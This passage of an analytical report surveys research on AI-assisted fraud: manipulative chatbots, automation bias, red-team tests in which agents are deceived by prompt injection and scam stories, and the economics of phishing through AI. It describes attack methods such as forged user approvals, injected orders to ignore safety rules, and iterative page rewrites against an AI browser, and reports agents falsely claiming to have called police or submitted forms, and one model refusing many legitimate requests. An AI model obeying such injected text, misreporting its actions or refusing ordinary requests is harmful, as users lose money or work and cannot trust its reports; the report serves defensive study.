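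Chatbots using such tactics obtained the information they sought in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for a chatbot that had the same aim but didn't use the tactics. The tactics therefore seem to have tripled the success rate. But the paper also gives 32.7% for what appears to be the same baseline, and compared with that, the success rates with the tactics were 1.4 to 2.2 times as high, at 46.2% to 73.3%. The chatbot with the highest rate chose its tactic to suit the user. According to the study's description, its 84 participants were divided among 14 conditions, or about six per condition. Nobody checked whether the information was true.

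Manipulation did not lower participants' trust in the chatbots. The adaptive version's trust ratings were no lower than the baseline's when it sought specific information, and higher when it collected whatever it could. One participant gave a phone number in return for "personalized reminders". Another refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it.

Both studies used chatbots that were malicious from the start, so they resemble an attacker's custom chatbot more than an assistant that has read a poisoned email. They show that a manipulative chatbot gets more out of people than a bland one, but they can't show whether it gets more than an equally manipulative email or phone call would.

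### Why people might believe an assistant

Users who delegate a task may stop asking whether it is safe, and a summary can hide cues such as an odd sender address. Researchers have proposed two more reasons:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little.
- **Fluent answers** sound competent, and a friendly conversation can make the assistant seem like a colleague.

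The best evidence for automation bias comes from an experiment at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked professional security analysts to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so the researchers planted two in each queue: one phishing email that the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email that it appeared to flag.

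Analysts who saw the agent mark a phishing email as safe missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% without AI. They could still examine the whole email, including its text and links, so reassurance from an AI can make trained people miss an attack even when they have all the cues. However, the agent had also moved the emails it flagged to the front of the queue. Analysts therefore reached the planted email among a long run of harmless ones, which may have made them less alert regardless of the verdict.

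The same experiment shows people checking AI advice. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of analysts agreed with it, but 48% of the control group had also judged such an email malicious, and chance could explain the difference. The analysts seem to have investigated the agent's warnings but accepted its assurances that an email was safe. This helps attackers, who want the assistant to reassure people.

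Trusting the agent was also sensible, because Bono had told the analysts that it was right about 95% of the emails it cleared. With its help, they correctly cleared about four more of the 19 harmless emails in each queue. Trusting a good assistant improves most decisions, but an attacker who can deceive the assistant benefits when it is wrong. Ordinary users rarely know their assistant's error rate, so they may trust it more or less than these analysts did.

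The most informative experiment on fluent answers is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that merely listed them first, 26.8% did, which is not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%.

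Moving the same offer from a search page to a chat therefore had little or no effect, while active persuasion had a large effect. This is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever an assistant shows them. If this holds for fraud, an assistant that only lists a scammer's link would help the attacker much less than one that argues for it. But choosing a free book is much less risky than entering a bank login. The experiment also had no group that read equally persuasive text from a shop or a salesperson, so it can't show that the words worked better because they came from an AI.

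Salvi and colleagues also found that people rarely notice promotion. On average, participants scored 2.9% for identifying the promoted books on the search page and 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot. Failing to notice manipulation, as most HAT-Lab participants did, is therefore not unique to AI. Warning people about the promotion and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share who chose one only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intentions was harder to detect (9.5%) but also persuaded fewer people (40.7%). An attacker may face the same trade-off between being convincing and going unnoticed.

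How much people trust AI beforehand may matter too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that the summaries swayed people more if they already trusted AI. HAT-Lab's evidence is mixed. Participants who noticed an attack had begun with slightly less trust in AI (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), but in a separate analysis initial trust made no difference. Trust in the agent's output during the task was much more clearly linked to noticing attacks. The least trusting participants noticed 23.2% of attacks, and the others 7.0%. However, participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so noticing an attack may have lowered their ratings.

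The evidence for delegation is mostly self-reported. One HAT-Lab participant said they checked the agent's first few answers and trusted the rest because those were right. Another said they noticed no risk alerts because they were concentrating on the problem. Both accounts are believable, but people also overlook warnings when they work without an agent. No experiment has isolated the effect of missing cues, though it may matter most for someone like Ruth, who reads only her assistant's summary.

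### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would send one request, such as Ruth's payroll verification, to people chosen at random to receive it in different forms:

| What the person sees | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| The attacker's original email | The rate for ordinary phishing |
| An email from the same sender, worded like an assistant's summary | The effect of better wording |
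| The summary from the assistant, with the original email beside it | The effect of the assistant's endorsement |
| The summary from the assistant alone | The effect of hiding the original's cues |

The link would lead to a harmless copy of the login page, and the researchers would count how many people enter a password. They should also send genuine requests in all four forms. If people who read summaries also comply more with genuine requests, they may just be getting more work done.

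The summaries should be identical for everyone, because live assistants would withhold some messages and word the rest differently, making it hard to separate the model's behaviour from the user's. A second experiment could then use live assistants and count everyone the attacker targeted, including people whose assistant withheld the message. Leaving them out would overstate the attacker's success.

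In the 2024 lateral phishing test, about 5% of recipients entered data. If a compromised assistant doubled that rate to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,740 across four groups. If it raised the rate only to 7.5%, they would need nearly 1,500 per group. The German university that tested AI-written phishing on 7,741 employees had enough people for a study of either size.

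Testing each person both with and without AI would take fewer participants. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used this design to study websites that manipulate their visitors' choices. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. In a phishing study, someone who recognises the first fake request may be on guard for the second, so the two would have to differ and arrive weeks apart.

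The experiment should also use an assistant that people already rely on. HAT-Lab's participants spent 20 to 25 minutes working with agents they had never used, which is too little time to build the trust that comes from months of good answers. An employer that provides an assistant and already runs phishing exercises could test its own staff and compare new users with people who have had the assistant for a year.

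## How often do AI agents fall for deception themselves?

If Ruth's agent acts on a scammer's email without consulting her, she has no chance to become suspicious, so the attacker only has to deceive the agent. Researchers measure how often this works by staging attacks on agents, which is known as red-teaming. Reported success rates for models released in 2026 range from zero to almost 97%, largely because the tests differ so much.

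### How a red-team test works

A researcher gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising Ruth's inbox, and puts the attacker's text where the agent will read it, for example in one of the emails. Then a person or a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

The measured rate at which agents are deceived depends on what counts as a successful attack. One test may require the agent to complete a payment, while another counts a draft reply that gives away a password. The rate also depends on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. Fixed attacks are the same for every model, which makes models easy to compare, but developers can train against attacks they have already seen. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's response and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

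AI agents can fall for deception far more often when the attacker revises failed attempts. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had asked it only to read and summarise. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. Fixed emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. When another AI model wrote the emails and revised each one that failed, with up to 45 tries per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

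The extra tries explain only part of this, because the attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. That model also had access to the assistant's instructions, which a criminal would usually have to guess. An unwanted acknowledgement does much less harm than a payment to a scammer, so the 96.7% is weak evidence of how often the same assistant would hand over money.

### A plausible story or an injected order

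Many of the successful emails contained a forged message from the user, quoted further down the thread, that seemed to approve the reply. The assistant treated this forged approval as the user's own instruction, although it recognised an injection attempt when a plain email only claimed that the user had approved.

An attacker can inject an order telling the agent to disregard its user and pay an invoice, or can make up a plausible story that the user approved the invoice yesterday. The story gives the agent a reason to pay without asking it to disobey anyone, and it is harder to filter out because such claims are sometimes true.

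Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version of each pair, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two of Meta's detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training a model to resist injections didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed authority, and a version trained against injection replied to 88%. But the trained version also replied to 85% of the neutral emails, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. It seems to have become more likely to send email in general, and the false claim raised the reply rate by only about three or four percentage points in either model.

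### Agents in realistic scams

He and colleagues tested both kinds of deception on the same tasks. Their 320 scams, half in Chinese and half in English, cover eight areas of daily life, such as payments, shopping and work. GPT-5.4 played the scammer throughout. In one English task, it poses as the user's mother and says the user's father is in hospital. It asks for $50 for parking and food, then for money for medicine and a relative's flight. Along the way, it also asks for the password to a fake patient portal.

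He and colleagues' main measure, D4, is the share of tasks in which the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked credentials, according to the simulated apps' logs. A ¥50 loss counts the same as a ¥40,000 loss in D4, so a separate measure, D1, records the user's average financial loss per task.

In a second round, the scammer's messages also included direct orders, such as to ignore safety rules and make the transfer immediately. The table shows six of the 11 models.

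| Model | D4, Chinese: story alone | With injected orders | Loss per task: story alone | With injected orders | D4, English: story alone | With injected orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | ¥67 | ¥437 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | ¥53 | ¥496 | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | ¥142 | ¥46 | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | ¥1,207 | ¥506 | 38.8% | 27.5% |
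| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | ¥1,737 | ¥1,170 | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | ¥3,536 | ¥891 | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Injected orders made eight of the 11 models easier to deceive in Chinese, but they made Opus 4.6 much harder to deceive. He and colleagues think that Opus 4.6 recognises an injected order and then distrusts everything else the scammer writes. The GPT models resisted the scammer's story better than the injected order, which suggests that resisting one kind of deception doesn't make a model good at resisting the other.

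GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 moved in the same directions in English, so the contrast is unlikely to be chance. The cause is less certain. GPT-5.4 wrote all the attacks and may write orders that work well on GPT models.

In Chinese, the orders reduced the average loss for nine of the 11 models. The scammer's story escalates gradually, and an abrupt order interrupts it, so the agent either pays a small sum early on or refuses altogether. Qwen3-8B fell for slightly more scams with the orders, but its loss per successful scam dropped from about ¥4,200 to about ¥1,000. The exceptions, the two GPT models, lost six to nine times as much with the orders as they did without them. In English, the average loss fell for only five of the ten models tested.

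Including the orders would therefore help a scammer against GPT-5.4 but hurt their chances against Qwen3-8B in Chinese. Attackers often don't know which model a victim's agent uses, so they may have to guess.

A low D4 can also mean that an agent refuses nearly everyone. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts. Adding safety instructions cut its D4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, but it then refused 55% of legitimate requests. Injected orders brought its D4 back up to 45.0%. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, carried out every legitimate request but did hardly any checking.

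None of the 11 models checked even a third of the claims it could have checked. Checking matters, because scam success rates jumped at the difficulty level where the agent could no longer reach anyone to confirm the story. Agents also falsely claimed to have taken actions such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 did so 195 times in 160 Chinese tasks. He and colleagues conclude that much of its apparent safety comes from such claims. That seems too harsh, because the logs show whether money moved, and the user loses no money when an agent falsely tells a scammer that a payment has gone through. The false claims are a problem, though, when the user believes them and thinks the police have been called.

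These rates are for whole conversations, which could last dozens of rounds, so they should be higher than rates for a single email. The scripts were also very good, since people spent about an hour on each one and consulted anti-fraud specialists. They succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best scripts written by an AI model alone, which tended to ask for too much too soon. The simulation also had no second identity check by a bank and no transfer delays, either of which might have stopped some of the payments in real life.

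### Phishing emails tuned to the agent

A single email gives the attacker less room to build trust, but it can still work if the attacker adapts it to the agent. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gave an inbox assistant one email at a time and asked it to choose what to do. The study counted the phishing as detected if the assistant reported, archived or ignored the email, or unsubscribed. It counted the assistant as complying if it chose to click the link or provide information, or if it drafted an unsafe reply. The test didn't carry out the assistant's choices.

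Tan and colleagues first tested six AI models on old phishing emails from public collections. All six detected every email and complied with none. The researchers then had one AI model write new emails while another revised its writing instructions, keeping each revision that made the emails better at fooling the target. The emails had to be realistic and could not contain injected commands, so they relied on persuasion.

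Six models each received phishing emails tuned to them. Qwen3.7-Plus complied 83% of the time, Kimi K2.5 58%, Grok 4.20 25% and GPT-5.4 9%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 never complied. These percentages are consistent with only about a dozen emails per model, and a model that complies with one such email in five would still resist all twelve about 7% of the time. The evidence for Sonnet 5 is stronger because it also resisted the emails tuned to the other five models.

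Tan and colleagues then wrote one general set of instructions and tried the resulting emails on nine other models. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max each complied with between five and ten of the 11 phishing emails. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with one. Someone who runs an email agent on a cheap or old model may therefore be taking a much larger risk.

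The stronger models' detection rates are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 both reported all 11 phishing emails in one batch, but they also reported five and four of the nine harmless emails, respectively. Ruth would soon switch off an assistant that reported half her suppliers' genuine emails as phishing. Both models made fewer such mistakes in the other batches.

The most effective emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way. For example, a supposed colleague would mention last Thursday's meeting and then ask for a missing access token. Messages that appealed to authority and urgency did badly. When these appeals replaced the reference to ongoing work, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected every email and complied with none. GPT-5.4 had detected only 25% of the originals. Security courses have warned people about urgent messages from the boss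 for years, and the models' training data probably includes many of those warnings.

### One agent persuading another

An attacker can also use an agent to deceive another agent. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, studied an agent that prepared factual briefings with help from others. The agent had agreed to help with a briefing, but its user had not approved publication. A hostile agent then proposed releasing the briefing outside the organisation. The targeted agent tried to release it in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%) when the hostile agent asked it to review the proposal on its merits, and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) when the hostile agent instead appealed to the earlier agreement.

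This fits Tan and colleagues' finding about ongoing work, but the appeal may have had less effect than it seems from the numbers. Asking an agent to judge a proposal on its merits encourages it to be careful, which could have lowered the first figure. In another condition, with no earlier agreement, the agent tried to release the briefing in all 60 cases, so an attacker would have done just as well by simply asking.

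Claiming authority made no measurable difference, but the agent requested the unapproved action in all 60 cases without the claim, which left no room for an increase. All these results come from Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so they show how such an attack can work but not how often it would succeed against a leading model.

Boots also found that letting the agent see where each report came from raised its rate of unauthorised requests under attack from 47.5% to 76.3%. The rate fell to 15% when the agent also received validated evidence and instructions to check what the user had permitted. A plausible reason for the increase is that an authentic source looks trustworthy, even though authenticity doesn't give it the right to approve anything.

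### Attacks that stay hidden from the user

An attacker benefits if the agent doesn't mention what it has done, because a user who notices a fraudulent payment within the hour may still be able to stop it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition whose scoring included whether the agent kept its actions from the user. In one scenario, the attacker's text had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

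The competition had a $40,000 prize pool and drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attack success rates are higher if every harmful action counts, even when the agent's final answer gives the user a clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about half of those its final answer gave no clue. For Opus 4.5, the answer gave no clue in only about a quarter of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

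*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) attributes the difference to whether the agent returns to the user's task after following the injected instruction. If it does, its final answer may show no trace of the attack. The user could still check the log of the agent's actions, but such logs are often too long to read. The tests covered single requests, and a user might notice something later in a longer conversation.

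The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that criminals usually lack. On the other hand, the rates include every experiment by every participant, many of whom were beginners, so a skilled attacker would do better than the average. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single participant submitted all 63 successful versions of it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports similarly rare success in two earlier competitions, where about 2% of distinct entries worked.

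Attacks that succeeded against the strongest models were the most likely to work on others. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers may therefore benefit from testing new attacks on the hardest target first.

### What the developers report

Most of the competition's models are now more than a year old, and newer models do better in their developers' own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect injections in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance for the newer model, so its failure rate was 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of Sol's.

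However, OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra and to generate these test attacks, so Astra may do worse against attackers that use different methods. In He and colleagues' scams, the model they list as GPT-6 failed 42.5% of the time once the scammer added injected instructions. That figure covers long conversations and a different kind of attack, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it does show that a low failure rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

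Anthropic's attack success rates vary with what the agent is doing. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a June system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the same system card as giving a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents using Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

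When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model had an advantage because nobody had designed any of these attacks to beat it.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can keep trying, so a low rate per attempt may not protect an agent for long. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

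1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The table gives the same calculation for the failure rates of OpenAI's two models.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
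| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts on Opus 4.6 would have had a 79% chance of at least one success. VentureBeat reports that the success rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Attackers succeed within a few attempts in the easy ones and may never succeed in the rest.

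Suppose, as an extreme example, that one agent in 100 falls for every attack and the other 99 never fall for any. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one agent at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who tries each of the 100 agents once is certain to succeed.

An attacker who learns from each refusal improves with every attempt, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, but repeated attempts may also get the sender blocked or alert the user. Resending the same email helps the attacker less than sending a new one, but it can still help because agents don't always respond the same way twice. Many attacks that had succeeded failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. If many people use agents built on one model, those agents' failures are also correlated.

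The number of attempts an agent faces is also uncertain. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. An agent that opened pages at random would almost never encounter one. An agent that reads email may face many more, since anyone who knows the email address can send as many attempts as the filter lets through.

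### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and other text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an argument that would hold even with such a boundary.

Suppose Ruth's agent reads an email saying that Ruth approved a payment by phone. In one case she did, and in another a scammer invented the call. If the agent can't check, it has the same information in both cases, so it must be equally likely to pay in each. The rate at which it pays these frauds and the rate at which it wrongly refuses the genuine requests therefore always add up to 100%. For example, an agent that pays one in ten of the frauds must also refuse nine in ten of the genuine requests.

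Better training can't remove this trade-off, because the email doesn't contain the information that would settle the question. Making the agent ignore all instructions in emails wouldn't remove it either, since the agent would then ignore genuine approvals too.

But the agent could ask Ruth, look for a digital signature or consult the payroll service's own records, and the two cases would no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and say that their proof doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist. They expect attackers to move to whichever claims the available checks don't cover. Results from He and colleagues suggest a more immediate problem, that agents seldom check even when they can.

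The argument also applies to people. Ruth's human assistant could not tell a true account of a phone call from a false one either, and companies still employ assistants. If prompt injection is solved only when no lie ever works, then fraud against humans is unsolved too. But the argument covers only believable lies, not hidden orders in a stranger's CV. The rate at which agents obey such orders could in principle fall to almost zero.

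Damianakis and Psounis report that researchers, including OpenAI publicly, broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. Some designs limit what an agent can do with untrusted text regardless of the model's output, which can rule out certain attacks entirely. The model is still just as easy to confuse, though, and a false claim can still do harm through the actions the design allows.

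The trade-off is often manageable because paying a fraudulent request and refusing a genuine one rarely cost the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 requests an agent can't check is fraudulent, and that refusing a genuine one costs $2 in delay. If each fraud costs $1,000, an agent that always pays loses $1,000 per 1,000 requests, while one that always refuses loses $1,998. If each fraud costs $10,000, always paying loses about five times as much as always refusing. An agent could reasonably pay small sums on trust and refuse large ones until Ruth confirms them. The scammers described by He and colleagues would respond by asking for many small sums, so the limit would have to apply to the total.

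## Does the intermediary make attacks cheaper, larger or more successful?

An attacker who wants Ruth's payroll login can email her, advertise a lure on an AI company's site, get her assistant to relay the request, or try to deceive her agent. The choice depends on the terms of the profit formula and on how many people each route can reach. Nobody has published all of these figures for any route through AI. In the table, "measured" means someone counted the figure in a real attack, a market or an experiment, "inferred" means it comes from a similar case, and "unknown" means no usable figure exists.

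| | Ordinary email | Hosted lure | Relayed message | Deceived agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | Measured: $0.00002 to $0.01 per email | Inferred: $2 to $5 per advertisement click, from what legitimate advertisers pay | Inferred: the price of an email, or almost nothing per person for text planted on a popular page | Inferred: the price of an email |
| Pass rate | Measured: from almost none to almost all, depending on the filter | Unknown: search companies don't say how many such advertisements they reject | Measured for research agents, which cited planted text in 38 to 51% of reports; unknown for everyday assistants | Measured in tests only: 0 to 97% of attacks succeed |
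| Compliance rate | Measured: 5.1% of recipients entered data in one 2024 test | Inferred: about 0.4% of page views for FakeAgent, but possibly anywhere from 0.13% to 16% | Unknown | Does not apply, because no person decides |
| Cash per victim | Inferred: $136, from industry estimates | Unknown: probably more than one password is worth, because an infostealer takes many | Unknown: reported losses range from hundreds of dollars to $2.1 million | Unknown: depends on what the agent can spend or read |
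| People within reach | Measured: tens of millions of emails a month from one criminal service | Measured: 7,100 and 15,600 page views for two lures | Unknown: depends on how many people ask the right question | Unknown: depends on how many people give agents access to money or passwords |

Advertised lures cost far more per contact than email, while the other two routes cost about as much as email or less. No published figure shows that any of the three routes produces more victims from the same number of people. HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they complied.

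The email prices vary because they cover different things. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) puts bulk spam at $20 to $50 per million emails, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *The economics of spam*, give a retail price of $60 and add that botnet operators pay much less. Filters stop most of this spam. Heiding and colleagues' estimate of one cent includes a steady supply of new domains, so that more of the emails arrive.

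### What each route needs to break even

This calculation assumes that a click on a search advertisement costs $2, an email costs a tenth of a cent, and the attacker has no fixed costs. The attacker breaks even when the share of contacts who become victims equals the cost per contact divided by the cash per victim. For email, contacts include everyone on the mailing list, even people whose filters stop the message.

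| Cash per victim (assumed) | Advertisement at $2 per click | Email at $0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 0.01% |
| $136 | 1.5% | 0.0007% |
| $500 | 0.4% | 0.0002% |

If a victim is worth $10, one visitor in five has to comply for the attacker to break even, which is hardly realistic. At $500, one in 250 is enough. FakeAgent infected 29 organisations from the 7,100 page views that Securonix reports, or about one per 245 views, so it would just about have broken even at $500 per victim.

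A click costs 2,000 times as much as an email in this example, so to match email's cost per victim, a person who clicks has to be 2,000 times as likely to become a victim as a person who is sent an email. That is less demanding than it sounds, because someone who clicks is already on the attacker's page, while most emails never produce a visitor. Storm's pharmacy campaign sent about 33,000 emails for every visitor. At $80 per million emails, that is $2.64 per visitor, more than the assumed price of a click.

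Personalised phishing attracts visitors more cheaply if the emails reach people's inboxes. At the German university, the emails cost under three cents each and 10% of people clicked, so each visitor cost about 30 cents. But the university had let those emails through its spam filter. If the filter had stopped nine in ten, each visitor would have cost about $3.

Visitors from search also arrive wanting help, so more of them may comply than email readers. Suppose an attacker has $2,000 to spend and each victim is worth $136. The attacker could buy 1,000 advertisement clicks. If 3% of these visitors comply, the attacker gets 30 victims and a profit of $2,080. The attacker could instead send two million emails for the same amount. If filters let through 1% of them and 0.1% of the 20,000 readers comply, the attacker gets 20 victims and a profit of $720. Each click costs 2,000 times as much as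 an email but is 3,000 times as likely to produce a victim.

All of those inputs are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time while keeping the $2,000 budget:

| Change | Profit from advertisements | Profit from email |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,080 | $720 |
| Half as many people comply | $40 | −$640 |
| Each victim brings in $10 | −$1,700 | −$1,800 |
| Each victim brings in $500 | $13,000 | $8,000 |
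| A click costs $5.42 and an email costs one cent | −$494 | −$1,728 |
| Filters let through 10% of emails instead of 1% | $2,080 | $25,200 |

The mail filter makes the biggest difference to whether email or advertising works better for attackers. Email becomes the better choice once filters let through more than 1.5% of it, so advertising is most attractive for reaching people with good filters. Better filters may be one reason attackers have turned to search advertisements.

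A price of $2 per click is probably too low for many searches. The average cost per click was $5.42 across 13,474 US campaigns that ran between April 2025 and March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads CPL drops for first time since 2020* (2026), which summarises a report by the advertising company WordStream. Advertisers paid $2 to $3 in the cheapest industries, such as travel and entertainment, according to Shopifreaks' *Google Ads CPCs rose to $5.42 in 2025* (2026). Clicks from people who want to clear disk space may cost less because few companies have a reason to advertise to them, while clicks from people searching for a popular AI product may cost more.

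At $5.42 per click, an attacker whose victims are worth $136 each breaks even if 4% of the people who click comply. Legitimate search advertisements convert an average of 8.18% of clicks, according to Search Engine Land's figures from the same benchmark data, which works out to $66 per conversion. However, a conversion may only mean that someone left their contact details, and most people would hesitate longer before pasting a command into Terminal.

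The high cost and the willing visitors both come from the advertisement rather than the AI company's address, since an attacker can just as easily advertise an ordinary fake website. The address is free, so any extra revenue it brings is profit. If it raised compliance from 3% to 4% in the example above, the attacker would make $3,440 instead of $2,080. Even if it had no effect on visitors, it could still help the attacker by getting more advertisements approved.

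With planted text, by contrast, nearly all of the cost is fixed. In the earlier example of a false helpline number, the scammer spends $1,000 and reaches 200 people a day. At $136 per victim, the scammer breaks even if 3.7% of those people comply when the number lasts one day, but needs only 0.12% if it lasts 30 days. Answering the phone also adds a cost for each caller.

An attacker can reach an agent that reads email for the price of sending an email. If each email costs one cent and filters stop nine in ten, the attacker breaks even when 0.07% of the emails that arrive produce $136 each. OpenAI's reported failure rate for GPT-6 Astra is 0.21%, almost three times as high, so even a low failure rate can make attacks profitable.

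But that calculation assumes that everyone on the mailing list has an agent with access to money. If only one recipient in 100 does, the break-even rate rises to 7.4%, far above Astra's failure rate. An injection that succeeds in a test also wouldn't always earn money. Attackers may not have to choose between people and agents, though, because they can write one email to deceive both.

### Correlated failure and testing in advance

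Suppose an attack reaches a million people, and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The attacker will deceive about 10,000 of them, almost always between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all instead rely on agents built on one model, there might be a 1% chance that the attack works on the model and therefore on everyone. The average is still 10,000 victims, but the attacker would deceive nobody 99 times out of 100 and all million people the other time.

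An attacker who sends a single untested attack gains nothing on average from this correlation, but anyone can open an account with the same assistant and test attacks there first. If each new version has an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker needs an average of 100 tries to find one that works. If each try costs $1 (an invented figure), $100 of testing raises the expected number of victims from 10,000 to a million. An attacker who tests an email on one person learns little about whether it will deceive the next.

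Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes a phishing test on the AI browser Comet. The researchers built a fake pet shop site and asked Comet to log in and submit a refund form. The first version was deliberately bad. Each time Comet refused, another AI model used its stated reasons to rewrite the page. Comet objected to the crude design, then to generic details, and then to a security notice and urgent wording. On the fourth version, it entered the login details and reported that it had submitted the refund form, although no such form existed. The process took less than four minutes.

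Guardio's researchers intercepted the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers, which contained much more of Comet's reasoning than the user normally sees. A criminal could do the same on their own computer. Guardio concludes that a page refined this way will work on everyone who uses the same agent, but it describes only one run and doesn't report trying the finished page on other accounts. The first page was also deliberately terrible, which makes the early improvements look more impressive than they are.

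Attackers can also train a model to write attacks before they have chosen their victims. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained attacking models on simulated tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, first against the small GPT-5-nano and then against stronger GPT-5.6 models. The attacking models were also effective on shopping and everyday tasks, against some models not used in training, and on a separate benchmark. An attacker can therefore pay for training once and spread the cost over many kinds of attack.

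Real failures are less correlated than in the all-or-nothing million-user example, even among agents built on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. An attack that worked on each user's agent half the time would deceive about 500,000 of the million users, which is still 50 times the average for an untested attack.

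Variety among models limits the damage further. If the million users were spread evenly over five models, and each model independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 4.9%, but usually only 200,000 users would then be deceived. The average number deceived would again be 10,000.

However, the models do not fail independently. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that beat GPT-5 also beat the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that beat weaker models failed against the strongest. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) similarly found that attacks optimised on open models did not carry over to frontier models. A variety of models therefore protects least against an attacker who can beat the strongest one. Attacks that work this widely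 are harder to find, so they take more testing.

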